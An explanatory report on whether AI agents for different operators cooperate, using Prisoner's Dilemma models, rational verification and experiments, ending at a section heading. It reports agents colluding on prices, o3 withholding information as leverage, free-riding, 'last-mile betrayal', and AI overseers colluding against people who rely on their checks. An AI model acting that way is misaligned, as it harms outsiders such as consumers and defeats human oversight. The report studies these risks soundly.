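# Whether AI Agents Cooperate Reliably, and How Their Cooperation Can Be Verified

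## What cooperation, conflict and collusion mean among AI agents

AI agents acting for different people or organisations cooperate when they reach an outcome that is better for all of them than if each had pursued only its own interests. This has become a practical concern because such agents now trade, negotiate, write code and drive for owners who have never agreed on common goals.

An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions. Most new agents combine a large language model, a program that is trained on text and takes instructions in ordinary language, with software that lets the model use tools. The agent plans a step, acts, observes the result and plans again. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, treats this loop as the defining feature of an agent. Self-driving cars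 and rule-based automation have such loops too. The operator is the person or organisation that deploys an agent and whose interests the agent should serve. Researchers often call the operator the "principal". Here, words such as "negotiate" and "collude" describe patterns of behaviour and do not imply human-like intent.

Deliberate links between agents are still uncommon. Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups in mid-2026 and found that companies mostly used agents for internal work and narrow customer service. Some one-sided cases already run at scale. Walmart's agents negotiate with human suppliers, and retailers' pricing software reacts to competitors' live prices many times a day.

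When agents belong to different operators, no single operator has authority over all of them, unlike in a team of agents that one company runs. *MPAC* (Qian, Fang and Li, 2026), which proposes a protocol for coordinating such agents, gives the example of two engineers, Alice and Bob, whose coding agents work on the same program. Alice's agent is fixing a fault in the login code while Bob's agent is reorganising the same files. One agent may silently overwrite the other's work, or the merged program may look correct but contain errors.

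Someone who controls both agents can settle a conflict between them, but when the agents have different operators, nobody can unless the operators have agreed on an arbiter beforehand. Trust is also weaker, because the other agent may follow different safety policies or have a reason to misreport what it is doing. Each operator keeps its own logs, so reconstructing what happened requires both sets of records. A company can rewrite its own agents' instructions or shut them down, but it can control another company's agents only as far as a contract or a platform's terms allow, and it may have no control over an unknown agent on the open internet.

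### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The standard model of the difficulty is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play a game of this form a hundred times. The mathematician Albert Tucker later added the story of two prisoners, each tempted to confess, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997).

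Suppose two agents, A and B, work for different operators and draw on the same reserve of stored electricity. An agent cooperates if it takes a modest share and defects (the general term for acting selfishly) if it takes as much as possible. Both choose at the same time and cannot make a binding agreement. In each cell below, A's payoff comes first.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
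| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same reasoning holds for B. So both defect and get 1 each, although both could have had 3 by cooperating. The argument holds for any payoffs where an agent does best by defecting alone, second best when both cooperate, third best when both defect, and worst by cooperating alone.

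Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no party gains by changing its own strategy alone. Formally, uᵢ(sᵢ\*, s₋ᵢ\*) ≥ uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ\*) for every party i and every alternative strategy sᵢ, where u is the payoff, the asterisk marks the equilibrium strategies and −i means everyone except i. If both parties defect, one that switched alone would lower its payoff from 1 to 0. If both cooperate, one that switched alone would raise its payoff from 3 to 5, so mutual cooperation is unstable even though it is better for both than mutual defection. *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Hao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) applies the same equilibrium condition to language-model agents.

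The equilibrium is the stable outcome, but players do not always choose it. Flood and Dresher's colleagues did not defect in every one of their hundred rounds. Language-model agents have come closer to the theory in single-round games. Tewolde reports in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that recent models consistently defected when they played once and no added rule rewarded cooperation.

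In social dilemmas like this game, each party gains by acting selfishly, but all are worse off if everyone does. Social dilemmas are a type of mixed-motive interaction, in which the parties' interests partly agree and partly conflict. The bad outcome can occur without any agent malfunctioning, because an agent that serves its operator perfectly will defect here when defecting benefits its operator. For this reason, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) argues that aligning each agent with its own operator cannot by itself make their interactions safe.

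### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort failures among AI agents into three categories, based on whether people want the agents to cooperate and how much the agents' goals overlap. The names of these categories are now common in the field.

Miscoordination is a failure to act together despite shared interests. For example, driving on either side of the road is safe only if everyone uses the same side. In an experiment by Hammond and colleagues, one language model had learned American driving rules, under which cars pull right for an ambulance, and another had learned Indian rules, under which they pull left. Together they failed to clear the way in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. The models were versions of GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old, so these results are weak evidence of how often current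 models would fail. But the cause, a clash between two conventions that each work on their own, does not depend on the model's age.

In October 2026, driverless taxis from Zoox, Waymo and Tesla blocked one another on a street in Austin, Texas. Herger (2026), in *First Robotaxi Triell*, describes the standoff and remarks that vehicles trained to cope with human drivers now have to cope with one another. A Chinese report, 凤凰网's *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), adds that the Waymo kept edging forward while the Tesla reversed and advanced without breaking the deadlock, and that cars from different companies had no way to negotiate who should go first. This is a borderline case of coordination failure, since each car would do slightly better if another gave way. It still qualifies because that advantage is small compared with the loss to all three when none of them moves.

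Conflict is mutually costly behaviour between parties whose interests partly differ. Hammond and colleagues use the word broadly, for any outcome of a mixed-motive interaction in which one party could be made better off without making another worse off. Mutual defection in the table above is conflict in this sense, even though it involves no hostility. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) provides another example, in which four language-model agents each have surplus electricity by day and need more at night. Each agent's goal is to keep its own service running, and none is instructed to protect their shared reserve. If they draw the reserve down too far, all of them lose service later. The experimenters also compute what a single planner could have achieved with the same reserve, to distinguish the agents' failures from scarcity. The paper's subtitle calls the result a coordination failure,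 but by Hammond and colleagues' classification it is conflict, because each agent has its own service to protect.

The losses can be large. *Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets* (2026) models households that schedule their appliances. When six agents each learned to serve only their own household, the highest cost was more than double that under central scheduling.

Collusion is cooperation among agents that harms outsiders or breaks rules requiring them to act independently. German petrol stations began to adopt automatic pricing software widely in 2017. Hammond and colleagues cite research by Assad and others which found that adoption raised margins over wholesale prices by 28% in local markets with two stations. Reid and colleagues, also citing Assad, give about 36% for markets with two or three stations. Both figures mean that motorists paid more, although the programs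 had no channel for making a deal. This is tacit collusion, which arises without communication or agreement and is therefore hard to prove. Language-model agents can also collude openly. According to *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to its rivals in a simulated vending business and later noted that "my pricing coordination worked".

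The distinctions matter for choosing a remedy. Agents with the same goal can often coordinate by talking, since one can announce a plan and the others have no reason to doubt it. Talking is less useful when an agent gains by misleading its partner, and sellers may use it to fix prices. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as AI improves. They don't predict the same for conflict or collusion, which more capable agents may make worse.

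### Who benefits and who pays

The payoffs in the table also describe two competing sellers, who cooperate by keeping prices high and defect by undercutting each other. Each seller still gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, but the extra profit now comes from buyers, who are not in the table. A test that counted cooperative choices would give the same score to this cartel and to the careful users of the power reserve.

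Tewolde therefore proposes asking who benefits from any cooperation and who is made worse off, and rejects the assumption that more cooperation is inherently safer. Applying this test requires listing the people outside the interaction and estimating how they would have fared without the cooperation. For the buyers, that means estimating the price they would have paid if the sellers had competed.

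The answer also affects who should do the checking. Most failures of an agent hurt the company that deployed it, so the company has a reason to find them. But Reid and colleagues point out that collusion usually profits the deploying company at consumers' expense. Collusion is also a problem outside markets. Several proposals for keeping advanced AI safe have one AI system check another's work, and they fail if the two cooperate against the people relying on the check.

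### What reliable cooperation requires

Reid and colleagues distinguish capability, which is success under given conditions, from reliability, which is consistent success over repeated trials. Repeating the same trial proves little about how an agent will behave over months of dealing with new partners, larger sums and differently worded instructions.

Game theory predicts that if every payoff in a game is multiplied by 100, a player who cares only about the payoffs should play the same way. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five commercial models, in ten-round games at ten payoff scales. All five models changed how often they cooperated. Grok 4.20 cooperated in 27% of its decisions at one scale and 91% at another, while Claude Haiku 4.5 varied only between 37% and 45%. Some models changed in opposite directions,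 so the average across models hid most of the movement.

The wording of the prompt mattered as much. The experimenters told some agents "You are cooperative" and others that they were selfish. At every scale, Grok and Qwen3 cooperated more when told they were selfish, and at the two smallest scales all five models did. The prompt presented the game as a criminal interrogation, so the models may have taken "cooperative" to mean helping the police, but the experiment did not test that explanation. Results also varied with the language of the prompt, perhaps partly because the Arabic and Chinese templates phrased the goal differently from the others. Han and colleagues conclude that a model's cooperation rate is not fixed, and their data support at least that conclusion.

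The same experiment doesn't show how the models behave with other partners, because each model played only against itself. Hammond and colleagues warn that a negotiating agent trained against too narrow a range of counterparts can become badly overconfident when it meets a new one. Cooperation can also change over time as agents adapt to one another and operators replace the models behind them. Reid and colleagues also describe "last-mile betrayal", in which an agent uses a long record of cooperation to build trust, then defects when the most is at stake.

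### Actions, dispositions and commitments

Verifying cooperation can mean checking what the agents did, how they are disposed to act, or what they are bound to do next. Each requires different evidence.

Logs, messages, transactions and prices are evidence of what agents did. When the agents belong to different operators, these records are useful only if they can be linked so that each action can be traced to an agent and its operator. Reputation systems depend on such records. But records cover only the situations that occurred. For example, an agent that always cooperates and one that plays tit-for-tat, cooperating at first and then copying its partner's last move, leave identical logs if their partner never defects. They behave differently only after a partner defects, when the first keeps cooperating and can be exploited, while the second retaliates.

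A disposition is a rule of this kind, and it covers situations that have not yet arisen. Evidence about it comes from controlled tests that vary the partner's behaviour, the stakes, the wording, and what the agent is told about whether anyone is watching. Even then, it is hard to infer the rule from the agent's moves. Han and colleagues compared each ten-round game with four textbook strategies, including tit-for-tat, and most games matched none of them exactly. They also stress that two models with equal cooperation rates may follow different rules.

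Hammond and colleagues say an actor is committed to an action when going back on it would be impossible or would leave the actor significantly worse off. The commitment is credible when others believe the actor will follow through. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an enforceable fine of more than 2 for defecting would commit an agent to cooperating. A lone defector would then keep less than 3, and cooperating would be better whatever the other agent did. Evidence of commitment can be a contract and the power to enforce it, or the agent's own program, which another party might read or run in simulation. The program is evidence only if it is the one actually running. Attestation is meant to establish this by providing a signed statement, usually from hardware, of which software is running on a machine.

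Even if an agent can prove that it is bound by a commitment, the commitment may serve a harmful purpose. Hammond and colleagues give the example of ransomware, which locks a victim's data until the victim pays. Ransomware is more effective when the attacker can credibly promise to restore the data after payment.

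## Working out from the incentives which outcomes are stable

An operator can learn a good deal about a planned interaction before running any agent by writing down five things: the parties, the actions open to each, the payoff to each party from every combination of actions, what each party observes before acting, and how often they meet. Hao and colleagues treat players, strategies, payoffs and information as the basic elements of such a description. Frequency is listed separately because a single meeting and a long relationship can have different stable outcomes.

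A description of the shared power reserve might read as follows. Agents A and B keep two companies' computing services running overnight from one battery. Each night, each agent draws either a modest amount of power (cooperating) or a large amount (defecting). The payoffs, taken from the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma table, measure how much service each company keeps running. Neither agent sees the other's choice until the meter reading arrives the next morning. Either company may leave the arrangement, so there is only some chance that each night will be followed by another.

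A list of affected outsiders, such as other customers on the same grid, should accompany this description, even though their losses do not change what the agents will do.

### Telling the games apart by their payoffs

Small changes in the payoffs can turn one type of game into another. Game theorists write R for the payoff to each party when both cooperate, P when both defect, T for defecting alone and S for cooperating alone. Clifton's (2020) research agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, calls a two-party game a social dilemma if it meets four conditions. Mutual cooperation must beat mutual defection (R > P), cooperating alone (R > S), and an even mix of exploiting and being exploited (2R > T + S). At least one of "greed" (T − R, the gain from exploiting a cooperator) and "fear" (P − S, the loss from cooperating with a defector) must also be positive.

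The table applies this test to four versions of the battery case.

| Game | T | R | P | S | Greed | Fear | Stable outcomes in a single round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | Both defect |
| Stag hunt | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | Both cooperate, or both defect |
| Chicken | 5 | 3 | −10 | 0 | 2 | −10 | One defects and the other cooperates, or both randomise |
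| Pure coordination | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | Both choose the same action |

The stag hunt takes its name from hunters who can catch a stag only together. The battery case becomes a stag hunt if an agent can neither store nor sell extra power, so that a lone heavy draw is worth 2 instead of 5. Neither agent then gains by exploiting a cooperator, but cooperating is still risky. If A thinks B will cooperate with probability c, cooperating earns A 3c on average and defecting earns 2c + (1 − c), or 1 + c, so cooperating is better only if c is above one half.

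Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, doubts that two states with only this problem would fail to reach the better outcome, since they could talk. Talk helps less if the agents distrust each other. Even an agent that intends to defect has a reason to promise cooperation, because it gets 2 instead of 1 if the promise persuades its partner to cooperate.

In chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. The battery case takes this form if two heavy draws trip a breaker and shut both services down, a loss of 10 each. Each agent then wants to draw heavily only if the other does not. In another equilibrium, both choose at random, drawing heavily with probability 1/6. Modest and heavy draws then have the same average payoff of 2.5, and the breaker trips on one night in 36. A rule about whose turn it is to draw heavily would prevent those failures,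 and neither agent would gain by breaking it alone.

In a pure coordination problem, both parties receive the same payoff in every outcome. Suppose the battery's controller accepts the agents' requests only if both use the same data format. Each agent gets 1 if the formats match and 0 if they don't. Greed and fear have the same signs as in a stag hunt, but here R = P and T = S, so neither format is better or riskier than the other. Either agent can therefore settle the choice by announcing a format.

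Shared-resource problems often involve more than two parties. Suppose a heavy draw on the resource gives the agent who makes it a gain of b, but causes a loss of c in later service, split equally among all n agents. Drawing heavily benefits each agent when b > c/n and harms the group when b < c. With four agents, b = 2 and c = 4, an agent that draws heavily gains 2 and loses 1 from its own draw, for a net gain of 1. If all four draw heavily, each gains 2 and loses 4, for a net loss of 2. Adding agents strengthens the incentive to draw heavily, because each bears a smaller share of the loss. These are the incentives of a Prisoner's Dilemma, but a reserve that fails only beyond some threshold can create a game closer to chicken.

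### When the agents expect to meet again

Repeated meetings can make cooperation stable in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because an agent that defects today may lose its partner's cooperation tomorrow. Suppose both agents use permanent retaliation: each draws modestly until the other draws heavily, and then draws heavily every night afterwards. Let δ be the chance, after any night, that there will be another. If both keep cooperating, each expects a total of

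3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

An agent that defects tonight gets 5 once and then 1 on every later night:

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good when 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

For other payoffs, the condition is δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). The threat of retaliation is credible because neither agent gains by stopping alone once both are drawing heavily.

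A chance of 0.5 is an easy threshold to meet, since it means the agents interact for only two nights on average. But the calculation applies only if neither agent knows which night will be the last. If the contract has a fixed end date, nobody can punish a heavy draw on the final night, so both agents defect then. They also defect the night before, because they have no future cooperation to lose, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier night. Experiments are needed to show whether language models respond to repetition in this way.

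Other details of the arrangement also change the required chance, as the next table shows.

| Arrangement | Condition | Minimum chance of another night |
|---|---|---|
| Daily meter readings, permanent retaliation | 5 − 4δ ≤ 3 | 0.50 |
| Daily readings, retaliation for two nights only | δ + δ² ≥ 1 | 0.62 |
| Weekly readings, permanent retaliation | δ⁷ ≥ 0.5 | 0.91 |
| Daily readings, permanent retaliation, one night worth ten times the usual | 2δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 20 | 0.91 |

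With weekly readings, a defector can collect the higher payoff for seven nights before its partner finds out. The last row shows why the "last-mile betrayal" described earlier can benefit an agent. The agent gains 20 by defecting on the valuable night and loses only 2 on each later night from its partner's retaliation.

Permanent retaliation is also fragile, because one false report of a heavy draw ends cooperation for good. If the meter makes that error on 1% of nights, the chance of getting through 100 nights without one is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Shorter retaliation lets the agents return to cooperating, but it deters less, so the two-night version needs a higher δ.

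The calculation also assumes that every night is the same game. With a real battery, the payoffs depend on how full it is at the start of the night, and experiments on shared energy reserves use stocks that change in this way. The threat of retaliation fails if a single defection can permanently remove the victim. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. The victim could not retaliate, however long the two had expected to be neighbours.

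### Why repetition also supports bad outcomes

Cooperation is only one of many outcomes that threats can sustain. The folk theorem, so called because game theorists knew it before anyone published it, describes how many there are. It states that if δ is close enough to 1, a repeated game has a Nash equilibrium for every achievable set of average payoffs that gives each party more than it could guarantee itself. Party i's guaranteed payoff is

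vᵢ = min over s₋ᵢ of max over sᵢ of uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ),

which is the most it can get when the others do their worst. In the battery case this is 1, because an agent facing constant heavy draws does best by drawing heavily too.

Equal cooperation, which gives each agent 3, passes this test. So does an arrangement in which B always draws modestly while A draws heavily on three nights out of every five, which gives A an average of 4.2 and B an average of 1.2. If any departure from this pattern leads to permanent heavy draws by both agents, B's average would fall to 1 if it resisted, so a sufficiently patient B accepts the arrangement. It is also an equilibrium for both agents to draw heavily every night, whatever the value of δ.

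The theorem therefore shows that cooperation is possible without predicting that it will happen. Cooperation may even fail because the two agents are following different equilibria. If A expects the unequal pattern and B expects equal shares, B will treat A's heavy draws as a violation and retaliate.

The two competing sellers have the same payoffs, so the threat of a price war makes collusion stable at the same threshold of 0.5. Fast monitoring and long relationships, which help the battery's users cooperate, can therefore also help sellers collude.

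### Why rational parties may still fight

Parties may fail to reach a bargain even when they know it would benefit them all. Fearon describes this puzzle in wars between states. Fighting destroys value, so both sides should prefer to agree on the likely result without fighting.

In Fearon's example, two parties can agree to split $100, or each can pay $20 to fight for all of it with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. More generally, suppose the prize is worth 1, A wins with probability p, and fighting costs the two sides c_A and c_B. If neither side likes to gamble, both prefer any split that gives A between p − c_A and p + c_B to fighting. He argues that two main obstacles can keep rational parties from settling in this range.

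One is private information combined with a reason to misrepresent it. If each side is certain that it would win, each values fighting at $80, and no split of $100 can satisfy both. They could correct this by sharing what they know, but each can get a better deal by appearing stronger than it is. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–5, the Japanese could not believably announce how good their forces were, and explaining how they planned to win would have made winning harder. An agent bargaining over the battery has a similar reason to exaggerate how urgently its operator needs power. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein argues that such failures are especially likely between AI and humans, partly because AI capabilities are hard to measure. Two operators could have the same difficulty judging each other's agents.

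The other obstacle is that neither side can commit to a peaceful split. Suppose whoever attacks first wins the $100 with probability 0.75. After the $20 cost of fighting, attacking first is worth $75 − $20 = $55. A peaceful split is therefore stable only if each side gets at least $55, which is impossible because the shares would total at least $110. Both sides would still prefer an even split to an even fight, but neither can trust the other to keep to it.

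A shift in power can have the same effect. Suppose the prize yields 1 every month, δ is 0.9, each side loses 1 by fighting, and the winner keeps the prize for good. B has an even chance of winning today but only a 10% chance from next month, perhaps because A's operator is about to install a stronger model. The prize is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so fighting now is worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 to B. Next month, fighting will be worth only 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 0 to B, and A will have no reason to offer more than that. Even if A gives B everything the prize yields this month, B gets only 1 by waiting, so B fights now. B would do better if they shared the prize equally every month, which would be worth 5 to each side, but B has no reason to believe A's promise to keep sharing.

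Fearon also considers whether indivisible prizes explain conflict, but finds this explanation less convincing because the parties could use side payments or a lottery. Clifton, drawing on work by the political scientist Robert Powell, describes a version of the lottery for AI systems. If both parties trust a simulator that estimates each side's chance of winning, they can award the prize by a random draw with those odds instead of fighting. The commitment problem remains, however, because the loser must still honour the draw.

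Better ways to commit can also create dangers. In the game of chicken, a driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel forces the other to swerve, but if both do it at once, they crash. Clifton warns that AI systems might race to make such commitments. Transparency could slow the race by exposing preparations early, or speed it up by letting opponents see commitments, which they must do for the commitments to influence them.

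The states Fearon describes have no court above them, whereas companies can often sue each other. The commitment problem he identifies is therefore most relevant to agents that act faster than a court could respond, or whose operators are anonymous or fall under different legal systems. Private information remains a problem even when courts can enforce contracts.

### Checking the equilibria by software

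Calculating stable outcomes by hand becomes impractical when agents have many actions and the situation changes from step to step. Computer scientists already use model checking, in which software examines a formal model of a system to see whether a property holds in every possible run. Requiring that can be too strict when agents have their own goals. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (Brice, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car, which would be safest left in the garage if its designers had to allow for all other drivers conspiring to kill the passenger.

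Rational verification considers only the runs that could result from rational choices. Wooldridge, Gutierrez and colleagues, in *Rational Verification*, define it as establishing whether a property holds in some or all of a system's equilibria. The user writes the property in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. For example, G ¬empty means that the battery is never empty. For a game 𝒢 and a property φ, the two checks are:

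- **Some equilibrium:** there is a σ in NE(𝒢) such that π(σ) ⊨ φ.
- **Every equilibrium:** for all σ in NE(𝒢), π(σ) ⊨ φ.

Here NE(𝒢) is the set of Nash equilibria, σ assigns a strategy to each agent, π(σ) is the run those strategies produce, and ⊨ means "satisfies".

Suppose the battery's users care about their long-run average payoffs, and the property to check is that both always draw modestly. This property holds in some equilibrium, because the threat of permanent retaliation can deter heavy draws, but not in every equilibrium, because constant heavy draws are an equilibrium too. An operator cannot choose which equilibrium the other agents will follow, so only the check over every equilibrium tests reliability. Checking whether the property holds in at least one equilibrium is still useful to a designer, because if it holds in none, rational agents will not settle on it until someone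 changes the rules.

*Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2020) describes EVE, a program that performs both checks. The user supplies a model of the agents' possible actions, a goal for each agent in temporal logic, and the property to test. EVE can also report whether any equilibrium exists and construct strategies that produce one.

A claim about every equilibrium is automatically true when there are none, so it is important to check that one exists. Brice calls this problem the "temptation of chaos" and gives an example in which one player always receives 0, yet the claim that this player receives more than 1 in every subgame-perfect equilibrium counts as true because no such equilibrium exists. Subgame-perfect equilibria must remain equilibria after any sequence of moves, which excludes empty threats. Brice proposes testing the claim against responses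 that are as close to rational as the game allows.

Computing time is a serious limit. When goals and properties can be any formula in standard linear temporal logic, the problem is 2EXPTIME-complete, according to *On the Complexity of Rational Verification* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2022). The worst-case time grows roughly like 2 raised to the power 2ⁿ, where n reflects the size of the input. This is about 65,000 for n = 4, 4.3 billion for n = 5 and 1.8 × 10¹⁹ for n = 6. Ordinary model checking in the same logic needs memory that grows only polynomially.

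Restricting what the user can express reduces the computation needed. Gutierrez and colleagues study a fragment of the logic for statements such as "if the battery is recharged again and again, each service runs again and again". When both the agents' goals and the property to be checked take this form, checking whether some equilibrium satisfies the property takes only polynomial time for a fixed number of agents. When the property takes this form but agents maximise their long-run average payoffs, the problem is NP-complete, which is still far easier than the general case.

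Other changes make the problem undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case. Brice proves this for energy games, in which each player must keep a running balance from falling below zero. The balances in those games have no upper limit, whereas a real battery can hold only so much charge. A model with a fixed capacity and whole-number charge levels therefore avoids this obstacle, though it may be very large. The problem is also undecidable when more than two players have incomplete information about the state of the game.

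Language-model agents fit these models badly. EVE assumes a finite set of states, deterministic strategies and agents that can all see the full state of the game. Language-model agents usually choose their words partly at random, and each may see messages that the others cannot. Their possible actions include almost any text, as Hao and colleagues point out. The survey also describes a model in which agents choose how to reason, and whose equilibria can differ from the classical Nash outcomes. An instruction also does not give an agent a precise goal. Language models that change their behaviour when every payoff grows by the same factor are not maximising those payoffs in the way the theory assumes.

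*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) reports that, to its authors' knowledge, nobody had yet used formal verification to check whether language-model agents follow a negotiation protocol. The paper uses software that checks each message against fixed rules while the agents negotiate. This check is fast enough for live use but does not prove how the agents will behave in situations that have not occurred. An operator can bring the agents closer to a formal model by accepting only a fixed menu of actions, such as a modest or heavy draw, and ignoring everything else they write. Verification software can then check the rules of the interaction and find its equilibria, but only experiments can show whether the agents play them.

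## Testing whether agents cooperate in controlled games

Cooperation should be easiest when agents lose nothing by helping and the operator has told them to help. If they fail even then, a conflict of interest cannot be the reason. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) built a game with these conditions in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* and ran it with eight language models.

Ten copies of one model act as colleagues in a company for 20 rounds. They start with 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget, divided among them. Each agent always has two tasks to complete, and each task requires four particular pieces. A public directory lists who holds what. On its turn, an agent can request pieces, send copies of its own and submit finished tasks any number of times. A finished task earns $10,000 for the agent that submits it. An agent earns nothing for sending a piece, but it loses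 nothing either because it keeps the original. Every agent is told to maximise the revenue of the whole system and cooperate with the others.

The best policy is simply to request every missing piece, send whatever others request, and submit each task as soon as it is complete. Each task takes two rounds this way, so ten agents with two tasks each at a time should finish about 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 tasks in 20 rounds. A program that followed this policy averaged 204. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79% of that ceiling, while OpenAI's o3 reached 17%.

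### Separating inability from unwillingness

A low score could mean that agents withheld information or that they were bad at the task. To tell these apart, Yadav and colleagues had software take over one side of the exchange. In one version, the software sent every request the agents needed to make, so a low score would suggest that agents were not answering. In the other, the software answered every request truthfully, so a low score would suggest that agents were not asking for the right information or not submitting finished work.

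The researchers also tried three remedies in the original game. The first stated the best policy in the instructions. The second paid the sender $1,000, a tenth of a task's value, for each piece it shared. The third hid other agents' revenues, public system messages and the agent's own earlier notes, in case comparisons were making the agents competitive. The table gives average output as a percentage of the ceiling.

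| Model | Original game | Requests automated | Answers automated | Policy spelled out | Payment for sharing | Comparisons hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 | 81 | 80 | 79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 | 69 | 62 | 55 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 | 63 | 60 | 65 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 70 | 75 | 82 | 67 | 58 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 | 77 | 67 | 57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 86 | 26 | 37 | 33 | 32 |
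| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 | 31 | 49 | 21 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 | 10 | 7 | 12 |

o3 could clearly do the work, since it scored 95% when software supplied the answers. It scored only 15% when the agents had to answer each other. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the opposite problem: it shared readily but was poor at requesting and submitting. GPT-4.1-mini did badly at both.

The agents' private notes support the diagnosis for o3. About 39% of its notes contained language about withholding information or gaining leverage, compared with none of the notes by Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. In one note, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although the game offered nothing to bargain for.

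o3-mini is harder to explain. Its score fell from 50% to 17% when software made its requests, and help with requests should not hurt a willing agent. Almost none of its notes mentioned withholding, and it still answered 77% of requests. But it submitted only 61% of the tasks for which it had all the pieces, down from 95% in the original game. The flood of automatic requests may have distracted the agents from their own tasks. If so, the test counted a kind of inability as unwillingness. Anyone who uses this method should therefore check submission rates and response rates as well as total output.

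Yadav and colleagues conclude that explicit instructions help models that lack competence and that small payments help models that withhold cooperation. Their results only partly support this. Payment nearly tripled o3's output, but GPT-5-mini, which the automated versions had also marked as unwilling, gained more from instructions. Hiding comparisons appeared to hurt Claude Sonnet 4, though its runs varied too much for the effect to be certain. An operator would do better to try each remedy than to choose one based on the diagnosis.

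Their claim that capability does not predict cooperation rests on only eight models. The correlation between the models' general ratings and their cooperation scores was 0.16, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.6 to 0.8, so there could still be a strong relationship in either direction. The data do show that a capable model can cooperate badly.

### Whether reasoning makes agents selfish

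Two experiments from 2025 seemed to show that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, are less cooperative than other models. Both used public goods games. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) used a version in which each of four players either gives its points to a common pot or keeps them. The experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally among the players. Each point given returns only half a point to the giver, so a player ends up with more by keeping its points, but all four double their points if everyone gives. Keeping one's points while still taking a share of the pot is called free-riding.

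OpenAI's GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, contributed in 96 of 100 single-round trials. When the experimenters made it work through 15 steps of reasoning first, it contributed in 33% of trials. They then compared models with and without extended reasoning from four developers, in games that included a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma. In that game, GPT-4o cooperated in 95 of 100 trials and the reasoning model o1 in 16. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated in 96 trials and its reasoning version in 3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's cooperation fell only from 100 trials to 96 with extended reasoning, and DeepSeek-V3 cooperated in 3 trials even without it.

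Li and Shirado also mixed GPT-4o and o1 in groups of four for ten rounds. Within a mixed group, o1 earned more by free-riding. But groups made up entirely of o1 earned an average of 740 points, compared with 3,932 for groups made up entirely of GPT-4o. In groups with two of each, GPT-4o gave less as the rounds went on, and cooperation ended below 50%. An operator that compared agents only within a mixed group would have preferred o1, even though groups with more copies of o1 did worse.

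Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, gave seven copies of a model 20 tokens each per round for 15 rounds. Each round, the agents chose between a group whose members could spend tokens to reward or punish one another and a group without that option. Llama 3.3 70B contributed an average of 18.7 tokens to a shared pool, close to the 18.3 that people gave in the earlier experiment on which the design was based. OpenAI's o1-mini contributed an average of 5.4, and in 69% of its decisions it gave five tokens or fewer, which the study counted as free-riding. Every model rewarded more often than it punished, while people did the opposite.

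Even in this experiment, reasoning did not always lead to free-riding. At its medium reasoning setting, o3-mini never free-rode and gave about 11 tokens a round. Two later models that reason before answering weaken the link further. Gemini 2.5 Pro performed best in the information-sharing game, and Claude Opus 4.5 cooperated in 98% of the Prisoner's Dilemmas in a larger 2026 test described below. The 2025 results are good evidence about the models tested, but "reasoning" is too broad a category to predict how a new agent will behave.

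### Coding in pairs

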